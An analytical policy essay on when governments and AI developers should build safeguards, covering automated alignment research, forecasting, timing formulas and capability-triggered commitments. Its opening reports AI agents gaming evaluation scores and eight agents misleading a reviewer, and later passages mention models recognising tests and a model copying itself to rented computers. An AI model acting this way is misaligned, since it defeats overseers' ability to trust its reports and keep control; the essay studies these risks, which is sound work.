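The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

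The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But each researcher had at most eight hours to write up an idea and could not test or revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and it is exaggerated because the scores are noisy and only the highest was picked. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest.

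In a more informative comparison, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the one the deferral argument depends on, in which a model corrects a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, however. The comparison probably also overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

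Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. A failure that nobody has described has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They worry that harder failures may appear only over days of independent work and take many long runs to observe, in which case safety could improve more slowly than capability. Their monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing.

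Deciding whether a new system is safe enough to use is a different kind of task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that AI-run research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work. They point out that much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and that people make systematic errors in judging it. AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here they might come to light only after a dangerous system was in use.

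They also worry about evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose (the figures are invented) that three tests each have a 20% chance of missing a misaligned system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each test's misses have a cause common to all three, such as the system recognising that it is being tested. All three tests then fail together at least 10% of the time, more than 12 times as often. Multiplying the three figures would therefore greatly understate the risk, even though each figure is correct. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to produce such evidence.

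The automated study supports waiting in one narrow respect, since a funder could reasonably stop paying people to work out by hand how to make small models less sycophantic. It is weak support for delaying safety research in general, because the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from 2023. When Chen and colleagues withheld the literature survey in one run on the same failure, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, but this is only suggestive because each condition had a single run. People had also built and validated the benchmarks. If researchers had waited for automation, the agents would have had less research to build on and fewer ways to check whether their methods had succeeded. To the extent that the agents already work, they are a reason to start more safety research today.

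### The precedent of carbon removal

Climate policy is a well-documented case of relying on a future technology. Economists and climate scientists use models to find cheap ways of keeping warming below a chosen limit. In *Duality in climate science* (2015), the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 scenarios from such models that had at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. In 344 of them, people succeed in removing carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale, usually by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide. Almost nobody was doing this at the time. The method appeared so often partly because the models minimised total cost and counted distant costs as smaller than immediate ones, which favours cutting emissions less now and removing more later.

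In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on these technologies an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". If carbon removal worked as well as the models assumed, cutting emissions more slowly would cause only a small, temporary overshoot of the temperature goals, but if it failed, the world would be left with high temperatures and no way to reverse them. They were open to researching and perhaps using the technologies, but thought governments should plan to cut emissions as if carbon removal would not work at scale. A safeguard policy based on the same principle would fund the hoped-for development but plan as if it would not arrive.

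*The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, describes five phases of international climate targets, from general talk of stabilising the climate to the temperature limits of the Paris Agreement. New technological promises, from nuclear power to carbon removal, accompanied these phases, and modellers included many of them in their models. McLaren and Markusson argue that the promises repeatedly made it easier to put off cutting emissions. Their history shows that promises and delay occurred together, but not how much faster governments would have acted without the promises. Fossil-fuel interests and the cost of cutting emissions also explain a good deal of the delay.

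The comparison with AI is closest where an assumption enters a scenario for convenience and readers come to treat it as a plan. It fails in other respects, and three differences make waiting more defensible for AI. First, governments already knew how to reduce emissions in 2016, so they learned relatively little by waiting. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on much more capable AI, so regulators may learn a lot in the next few years. Second, better AI can directly help defenders, whereas burning more coal does nothing to improve carbon removal. Third, automated safety research has at least succeeded on a set of known problems, while carbon removal at the scale assumed in climate models was almost entirely hypothetical. Waiting is less defensible for AI in another respect, because a theft of model weights or a loss of control could happen suddenly and be impossible to undo, while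 warming builds up over decades in a way scientists can measure.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Forecasts of early AI could work in a similar way. Investors who expect powerful AI by 2028 have a reason to fund it now, and rival companies and governments have a reason to hurry. The money and haste could then bring the date forward. This can happen even if the forecasters hope to be wrong, as the AI 2027 team does.

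A self-defeating forecast changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the forecast less likely to come true. If a frightening forecast makes governments take precautions and nothing terrible happens, the forecast will look wrong even if it was accurate when published. Reassuring forecasts can also defeat themselves, which is a direct problem for the deferral argument. Suppose good cyber defences have an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if the government funds them and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who expects the funding publishes the figure of 80%. The minister reads it, decides the defences will arrive without government help and cancels the funding, and the chance drops to 40%. If the forecaster had published 40%, the minister would have kept the funding, and that figure would have been wrong too.

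A forecast can allow for its own effect if people respond to it gradually. Suppose the minister cuts funding in proportion to the published probability *p*, and each cut lowers the chance of success in proportion. Then a correct forecast must satisfy

p = 0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − p)

which gives *p* = 0.8 / 1.4, or about 57%. The economist Herbert Simon proved a result of this kind for election polls in 1954. In practice nobody knows how readers will respond to a forecast about AI, so it is more useful to publish both conditional figures, 80% with the funding and 40% without. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. A single probability tells decision-makers little about whether their own actions would change it.

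### Good reasons to wait

The case for waiting is stronger if we expect to learn more about which safeguards are needed than if we expect a later development to solve the problem. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A strict law based on its findings might have reduced dust while leaving more serious problems unaddressed.

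AI rules could make similar mistakes. If a law passed in spring 2025 had required developers to report their results on METR's original set of tasks, it would now depend on a test that has too few long tasks to measure the best models. Companies would still be paying to run the test, and officials might find the results reassuring. A method is also hard to replace once inspectors, consultants and compliance departments have organised their work around it.

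Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Society would then have time to notice problems and respond. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, could make things worse by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. Their argument is more convincing for harms that depend on widespread use, such as job losses or bad medical decisions, than for harms that a few people could cause with one capable model.

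In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, considers how it would feel to be wrong about timelines in either direction. He thinks some measures are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, including independent testing organisations, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy and more investment in the security of leading AI companies. Other measures, such as extreme security inside the companies or compulsory outside testing before release, make sense mainly if powerful AI arrives very soon. If it arrives later, he expects these measures to slow progress and cause a backlash. Companies might abandon strict security because their staff find it unbearable, and he sees the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, as a preview of the political reaction.

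These writers support waiting on some measures but not on others. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which counts against a rigid early rule but not against a flexible one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to start building resilience and collecting evidence straight away. Clark was becoming more worried that the short timelines were right, and he thought the measures he had supported so far would almost certainly be too weak if they were. The British rule on model weights partly fits his list of measures nobody would regret, which includes money for better security, but its fixed and very demanding standard is closer to the measures he fears people might come to regret.

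Waiting to learn also requires somebody to collect the information, which waiting for a rescue does not. A government that postpones a testing rule but pays for research into better tests may write a better rule in two years. If it postpones the research too, it will face the same choice later with less time and little new knowledge.

### Arguing from a frightening scenario

People who cite alarming scenarios to demand action now use a similar argument in reverse. They argue that there is reason to expect a disaster by a certain date because a scenario describes one, that the proposed safeguard would prevent or limit it, that a later decision would come too late, and that acting now would not make matters worse. They conclude that the safeguard cannot wait. Each step needs the same scrutiny as its counterpart in the argument for delay. The vividness of AI 2027's race ending is no better as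 evidence than the calm of "Slow Burn", and neither scenario has a probability attached.

The choice of safeguard also needs its own defence. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would involve slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Someone who finds AI 2027's race ending believable could still doubt that such a plan would work, or fear that a country that slowed down alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. The committee in AI 2027 worries about losing the lead in this way before it votes.

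A modest chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for one, but waiting for better defences usually requires a higher chance that they will arrive. Similarly, a householder can sensibly buy insurance against a very unlikely fire, but would be unwise to skip it because a rich relative might pay for a new house. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in milder ones. Plans made for milder scenarios are less likely to help in a crisis.

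An unnecessary safeguard is also easier to correct, in principle, than a missing one, because Parliament can repeal a security rule but nobody can recall stolen weights. In practice, laws are hard to repeal, research that a rule prevents may never be done, and false alarms reduce trust. Clark worries that people who dramatise a danger that doesn't appear will leave the public less willing to listen when a real one does. An early forecast can even discourage preparation. Someone convinced that everything will be decided in 2027 has no reason to begin a safeguard that takes until 2029, although it would be valuable if the forecast proved too early.

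The insurance comparison also fails when a precaution is very burdensome or creates dangers of its own. If a terrible possibility could justify any measure, however unlikely the danger, then the possibility of a misaligned AI escaping human control would justify slowing AI development, and the possibility of a hostile state building superintelligence first would justify speeding it up. An official who considers both scenarios has to ask how likely each danger is and how much the proposed measure would change it.

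## When to start: lead times and the cost of being early or late

An official who accepts that a safeguard is worth having must still decide when to start. The lead time, from deciding on a safeguard to having it working, can be several years for a law, a security standard or a trained inspectorate. A government that starts only when a dangerous capability appears will be unprotected for those years, while one that starts too early pays for protection it doesn't need yet. The right starting date depends on when the capability is forecast to appear, the lead time, and how the harm from starting late compares with the expense of starting early.

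### The best date to be ready

Let *c* be the yearly cost of having the safeguard ready before the dangerous capability arrives, including upkeep, compliance and any useful work the safeguard prevents. Let *h* be the average yearly cost of exposure, when the capability exists but the safeguard does not. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the capability has arrived by date *t*, and let *r* be the date the safeguard is ready.

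Now suppose the government postpones *r* by one day. With probability 1 − *F*(*r*) the capability has not arrived, and the delay saves a day's worth of *c*. With probability *F*(*r*) it has arrived, and the delay costs a day's worth of *h*. Postponing therefore pays as long as

c × (1 − F(r)) > h × F(r)

As *r* gets later, *F*(*r*) rises, so the saving shrinks and the cost grows. The expected total is lowest where the two sides are equal, which gives

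F(r) = c / (c + h)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor formula because it also gives the number of papers a newsagent should order. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a year of exposure costs the same as a year of early readiness, the government should aim for the median date. If exposure costs nine times as much, *c* / (*c* + *h*) is 1/10, and the safeguard should be ready by the 10th-percentile date, when there is a 10% chance that the capability has already arrived. At 99 times as much, the target is the 1st percentile. If early readiness instead costs twice as much as exposure, the target is the 67th percentile. For a capability with only a 60% chance of ever arriving, the probability never reaches that level, so the best choice under the formula is to do nothing.

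Aiming for the median when exposure is much more costly can be an expensive mistake. In the invented forecast used earlier to explain modes and medians, the chance of arrival reaches 8% at the end of 2027 and passes one half during 2032. Suppose a department gets ready at the end of 2032 instead of the end of 2027. Adding up the average probability of arrival during each of those five years gives the expected years of exposure:

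0.16 + 0.29 + 0.375 + 0.44 + 0.495 = 1.76

The department also avoids being ready too early for the other 3.24 years. With *h* at nine times *c*, the delay costs 15.84*c* and saves 3.24*c*, for a net loss of 12.6*c*, the same as the cost of being ready 12.6 years too early.

### Counting back from that date

Work has to start one lead time before *r*. Here are two invented forecasts for the same capability, with a lead time of three years and exposure nine times as costly as early readiness:

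| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | Start work | Start if aiming for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 2029 | 2036 | 2026 | 2033 |
| Slower | 2033 | 2050 | 2030 | 2047 |

The medians are 14 years apart, but the starting dates differ by only four years. Under the faster forecast, the capability is probably ten years away, but that does not leave plenty of time to prepare the safeguard. Forethought's broad forecast for transformative AI has a 10th percentile of three years, so under that forecast work on the same safeguard should start at once.

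The forecast has to be for the capability that makes the safeguard necessary, but most published timelines are for something broader. A model may be able to help design a pathogen long before any system matches professionals in every desk job, so an official who takes *r* from a timeline for general intelligence could start work on safeguards against that danger years too late.

With a five-year lead time, the faster forecast gives a starting date of 2024, which has already passed. When the date has passed, the best remaining choice is to start immediately, if the safeguard would still be useful after the capability arrives or the capability might arrive later than forecast. Forethought considers a similar case, a book that needs about five years to have any influence. It puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.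 Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, but they advise starting anyway and prioritizing whatever governments can finish quickly.

Lead times are uncertain, and this can mean work should start earlier. Suppose a capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2030 to the end of 2049, and the acceptable chance of a safeguard being late is 10%. There is a 10% chance that the capability arrives before 2032, so a safeguard that takes exactly four years should be started by the beginning of 2028. If the safeguard is equally likely to take one year or seven, the average is still four, but work should start by the beginning of 2027. The safeguard will then be ready either in 2028, with no chance of being late, or in 2034, with a 20% chance, which averages to 10%.

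The lead time for safety research may be the biggest unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI developer whose regulator promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how far development falls behind schedule. In the numerical example, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the danger must be halved 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months after rounding. Development can last up to 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus a year's delay. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the minimum would be about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

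Gan also finds that the developer can recover some of the lost time by doing only safety research at first and then repeating its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, capability research that would have taken half of the total at the start then takes only an eighth. In the example, a version of this policy that puts the spare computing power into safety research leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe when research is only just productive enough to guarantee both promises, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, all of it in the first two years. These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how much a real pause would achieve.

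The model also partly supports each side of the argument about waiting. Safety research may be more productive later because better AI models help with it, but a late pause cannot undo a breach of the risk cap that happened before the pause began.

### What waiting is worth

The timing rule assumes that the safeguard costs the same whenever the government builds it. People who want to wait usually expect it to become cheaper or unnecessary. Let *p* be the chance that the later development arrives if the government waits, and *S* the amount it would save. Let *q* be the added chance of serious harm from waiting, and *H* the cost of that harm. Waiting is better on average if

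pS > qH

With invented values of *p* = 0.6, *S* = 50, *q* = 0.02 and *H* = 1,000, the expected saving from waiting is 0.6 × 50 = 30 and the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the government should wait. But if the safeguard would have created demand for the later development, waiting might cut *p* to 0.3. The expected saving would then be 15, which is less than the expected harm of 20, so the government should not wait. Waiting breaks even when *p* is 20 / 50, or 40%. An official who has only a scenario in which the development arrives can't tell whether *p* is above or below 40%.

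The added chance of harm, *q*, is often the product of two probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives during the delay, and a 20% chance that somebody then uses it to cause the harm before the safeguard is ready, *q* is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. A safeguard with a long lead time is riskier to postpone because the period without protection includes the years it takes to build the safeguard as well as the delay.

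The official could also apply the formula to each part of the rule on model weights separately. Suppose the parts are rebuilding software and vetting staff, and their savings and risks simply add up:

| Part of the rule | Saving *S* | Added risk *q* | *pS* | *qH* | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding software | 45 | 0.005 | 27 | 5 | 22 |
| Vetting staff | 5 | 0.015 | 3 | 15 | −12 |
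| Whole rule | 50 | 0.02 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Postponing only the software work gains 22, compared with 10 for postponing the whole rule. The comparison of 30 with 20 was correct, but it led to the wrong decision about the staff.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

Averages can also mislead when a choice is permanent and the decision-maker will learn more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) are the classic treatments. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

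Here is a simple version with invented numbers. If the city builds the road now, the road is worth 100. If it builds in ten years, the road is worth 90, because drivers lose ten years of use. By then the city will know whether people value the forest at 180 or at nothing, and each is equally likely. A planner who replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average, 90, builds the road now. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it is worth 180 and build the road if it is worth nothing, which on average yields

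0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 = 135

Waiting is better by 35, even though it has a cost and neither planner is risk-averse. The gain is option value, which comes from being able to choose after learning more. Henry proved that planners who use averages in this way make irreversible decisions too often.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state that the result holds for all-or-nothing choices, or where benefits rise linearly with the amount invested. Other economists have argued that it often fails when the choice is a matter of degree and benefits are not linear. For instance, a firm choosing how much machinery to buy may sensibly buy more if it expects to learn about prices before it hires workers. Narain and colleagues reply that the critics mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant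 in practice. Fisher was defending his own result. The dispute is relevant to AI because many safeguards, such as data-centre security levels, are a matter of degree.

It is also less obvious for AI which choice is irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that environmental policy usually involves two kinds of irreversibility, one favouring early action and the other favouring delay. A government can relax the limit on a pollutant that proves harmless, but if the pollutant stays in the air for decades and proves worse than expected, the government can do little about what is already there. This risk favours a strict limit now. But if companies have to install expensive, long-lasting equipment to meet the limit, they cannot get the money back if the pollutant proves harmless, which favours waiting.

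A rule on model weights involves two irreversible losses, since companies cannot recover what they spend on rebuilding data centres and nobody can take back stolen weights. The decision on when to start therefore depends on the size of each loss and the speed of learning, not just on whether a loss is irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for climate policy. Its worked example can favour waiting when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but favours early action when learning is slow and the climate may tip quickly.

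AI policy doesn't fit either case well, because governments may learn about some things much faster than others. Forethought thinks we are very unlikely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is upon us, when only blunt responses will be left. Researchers may find out much sooner which security measures work. This favours leaving a safeguard's design open while making the preparations that any design would need, such as hiring inspectors and securing legal powers.

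A pilot is one way to shorten the lead time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers companies deciding when to adopt AI and compares full deployment, waiting and a limited trial. Waiting keeps a company's options open, and a trial does too while also building the ability to use them. The trial is valuable only if it changes what the company can do when it makes the main decision. By analogy, a government could try its security standard at one data centre. If that cut the remaining lead time from three years to one, then under the faster forecast the government could delay the full decision from 2026 to 2028, when it would know more.

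Developers also learn by building more capable systems, which is risky if the technology cannot be withdrawn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) weighs this against learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. It recommends a speed limit that adapts to what people learn, because this works well even if the regulator doesn't know how a firm learns or what it wants. A speed limit can also give governments more time to prepare, but merely postponing a safeguard does not slow developers down.

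### The argument over the costs

People who disagree about when to act often disagree about *c* and *h*, even when they talk about timelines. Sarma and colleagues set out both positions. The case for acting early is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulation may be chaotic. If governments prepare early and it arrives in 2050, they seem to lose only some early spending on testing, skilled staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway. On this view, *h* is many times *c*, and governments should aim for an early percentile.

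But acting early can do more harm than it seems to. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions can stop people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because research that never happens leaves no record.

Each side has chosen examples that favor its view. Testing and monitoring are relatively cheap, so they make early action look worthwhile, while badly designed regulation makes it look reckless. Since *c* differs so much between measures, a government shouldn't use the same percentile for all of them. It may want a testing team ready by the 5th-percentile date but a costly licensing system only by the 30th.

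Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between measures that are useful under any timeline and measures that depend on one. Measures useful under any timeline include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities and forums for international coordination. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume short timelines, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes long ones. Under the timing rule, a measure whose benefits at least match its burdens before the dangerous capability arrives has a *c* of zero or less, so the best time to have it ready is now. Being useful under any timeline is a demanding test, though, because a testing team has some value in every future but might still be a poor use of scarce experts if progress is very slow.

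Lead times also complicate a wait-and-see policy. Sarma and colleagues think governments can generally respond to job losses once they appear, because wages and employment are measurable. But retraining programmes, portable benefits and room in the budget for higher unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. Governments therefore need to start this work before job losses appear, even if they pay the benefits only afterwards. For security and safety, Sarma and colleagues would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond to demonstrated capabilities, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. That is a convincing argument for building the infrastructure early, but it does not show that every expensive security rule should come early.

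### Planning without probabilities

Some planners think nobody can supply a trustworthy *F*. They look instead for robust measures, which do acceptably well across many different futures. One common method compares regrets, meaning how much worse each choice turns out than the best choice for that future. The costs in this table are invented, with regrets in brackets:

| Choice | Capability arrives early | Arrives late | Never arrives | Largest regret |
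|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 60 (0) | 60 (20) | 60 (60) | 60 |
| Pilot now, decide later | 100 (40) | 40 (0) | 15 (15) | 40 |
| Wait | 300 (240) | 45 (5) | 0 (0) | 240 |

Of the three options, the pilot has the lowest maximum regret, although it is the best choice in only one future. The method needs no probabilities, but the planner still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and that judgment can change the result. If the planner leaves out early arrival as too far-fetched, the maximum regrets become 60, 15 and 5, and waiting becomes the option with the lowest.

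Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try out a related approach for governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They draw on robust decision-making, which tests plans against many futures and revises them as conditions change. They ask what a government would have to be able to do in a wide range of AI crises, without ranking them by likelihood. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to notice, and a responsible agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down.

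The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type of risk, the team chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. It also listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed system. Raters ask whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

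A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects. A worst-case rule counts only those with no substitute in the most severe scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32%. The agreement between rules therefore depends partly on counting capabilities that help only modestly.

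The paper found that all but one of the 13 capabilities it rated would generally need preparation before a crisis. The shortfall in these capabilities was larger for loss of control and concentration of power than for biological and cyber threats, where governments can use some existing institutions. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had prepared 11 might still fail. The recommended first steps, which need few resources, are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators the government could rely on.

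These results are provisional because the pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The research team did the rating itself and assessed each capability at most twice. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one, which probably made preparation look more valuable. And since every scenario counts equally, the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the results. The team also compared its scenarios with five British scenarios for 2030. Each of the team's scenarios fits at least two of the British ones, which the team takes to mean that the need for these capabilities is robust. But only 14% fit "Slow Burn", so a government in that future could regret much of the spending.

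Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the British government's National Security Risk Assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away. If it does, a risk will enter the assessment at most two years before it arrives, so a safeguard that takes three years to prepare will be at least a year late, however quickly ministers respond. But their sources for the two-year limit date from 2018 and 2021, and the practice may have changed since. Their own method identifies what a government should be able to do, but they acknowledge that it doesn't specify when to invest.

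### What the formulas leave out

The timing rule assumes that harm builds up steadily during exposure, but a theft of model weights can do most of its damage in a day, and finishing the safeguard a month later would achieve little. The rule also assumes that the finished safeguard works and that the capability arrives on a single date. In practice, protection is partial, and a capability may be unreliable for a year before it becomes dangerous. *F* also changes if the safeguard slows development.

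Uncertainty about the size of *H* is a deeper problem. If the example's other numbers stay at *p* = 0.6, *S* = 50 and *q* = 0.02, waiting is better only if the harm would cost less than (0.6 × 50) / 0.02, or 1,500. An official who thinks the harm could cost anywhere between 500 and 50,000 cannot tell from the formula whether to wait. The timing rule has a similar weakness for extreme harms. If exposure costs 999 times as much as early readiness, the target date is the one with a 0.1% chance of earlier arrival. Few forecasters give dates for probabilities that low, and there is little reason to trust the dates they do give.

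Some of the missing numbers are value judgements that research can't supply. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers without converting one into the other. People also disagree about how much weight to give the future. In an example from Pindyck, a benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only $14 at 4%. The people affected may differ too, since AI companies and their customers would bear much of the cost of an early security rule, while a late one could harm people who never used the product.

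Disagreement about how bad it is to be early or late can affect the start date more than disagreement about timelines. Suppose two officials accept the faster forecast and the three-year lead time, but one thinks exposure is nine times as bad as early readiness and the other thinks they are equally bad. The first should start in 2026 and the second in 2033, seven years later. Switching to the slower forecast would move the first official's start by only four years.

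## Safeguards triggered by capability tests instead of dates

An official who trusts no forecast can tie a safeguard to an event instead of a date. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises to apply a named safeguard if AI reaches a named capability threshold, whether that happens in 2027 or 2047. Such commitments were first proposed for nation states, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but leading AI developers have since adopted them voluntarily.

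### The four steps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For cyberattacks, the steps are:

1. *Name the capability.* OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model is "High" if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.
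2. *Test for it.* OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance, and can add slower studies by experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because attackers may find ways around refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound, since better tools may later get more out of the same model.
3. *Apply the safeguard.* A High model needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards against severe harm during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.
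4. *Hold back if the safeguard is missing.* OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

An internal committee at OpenAI advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

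None of these steps has a set date, so people who expect the capability in two years and people who expect it in twenty can agree to the same promise. If the capability never arrives, the developer has paid for the tests but not for most of the safeguards.

### Why a forecast is still necessary

Developers still have to start work on a safeguard early enough to finish it before it is needed. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a developer that starts only when its model crosses the threshold has to leave the model unused for a year to keep its promise. This protects the public and makes the developer bear the consequences of being late, which gives it a good reason to start early. A developer that didn't start early has an equally good reason to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold.

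One remedy is a lower threshold that serves as a warning. If the capability doubles every *D* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, the warning level should be

danger level / 2^(L/D)

Suppose, with invented figures, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 200 hours on hacking tasks, and that the safeguard takes 12 months to put in place. If the developer tests only every three months, it may discover up to three months late that a model has reached the trigger level, so the lead time *L* should be 15 months.

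| Testing | Warning level if the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 25 hours | 61 hours |
| Every three months | 15 hours | 45 hours |

The developer no longer has to predict when the capability will arrive, but it still has to predict how fast the capability will grow. This is usually easier, because recent tests are directly relevant and errors show up within months. Those errors can still be serious. For example, a developer that tests continuously, expects a seven-month doubling time and sets its warning at 61 hours will get less than seven months' notice if the true doubling time is four months.

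### Forecasts in the developers' frameworks

OpenAI has included forecasting among its processes for dealing with catastrophic risks since its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under the 2025 version, a forecast can lead OpenAI to test a model partway through development. The company also promises to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to treat a model that it forecasts will reach the Critical threshold with the same extreme caution as one that already has. But the main text doesn't specify how OpenAI makes these forecasts, what probability counts as "likely", or how far ahead to look.

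Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a safety margin into its tests. Its first version, from 2024, introduced early-warning evaluations, meant to raise an alarm before a model could reach a dangerous capability level between rounds of testing. Setting the alarm level requires forecasting how much a model can improve between rounds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, relies on a published roadmap of planned safeguards and on regular risk reports. A roadmap helps when safeguards take a long time to build, because work on them can begin without waiting for a test result.

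Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of their existing models. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

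In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code. It sorts cyber capability into three tiers, and its description of Tier 3 closely matches the Critical threshold. The summary doesn't estimate when OpenAI will reach Tier 3. The full framework may contain an estimate, but the public has no forecast to check. Ten weeks later OpenAI announced that it might have a Tier 3 model. Hospitals and software vendors could have used a forecast published in May to judge how long they had to prepare.

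### From High to Critical in seven months

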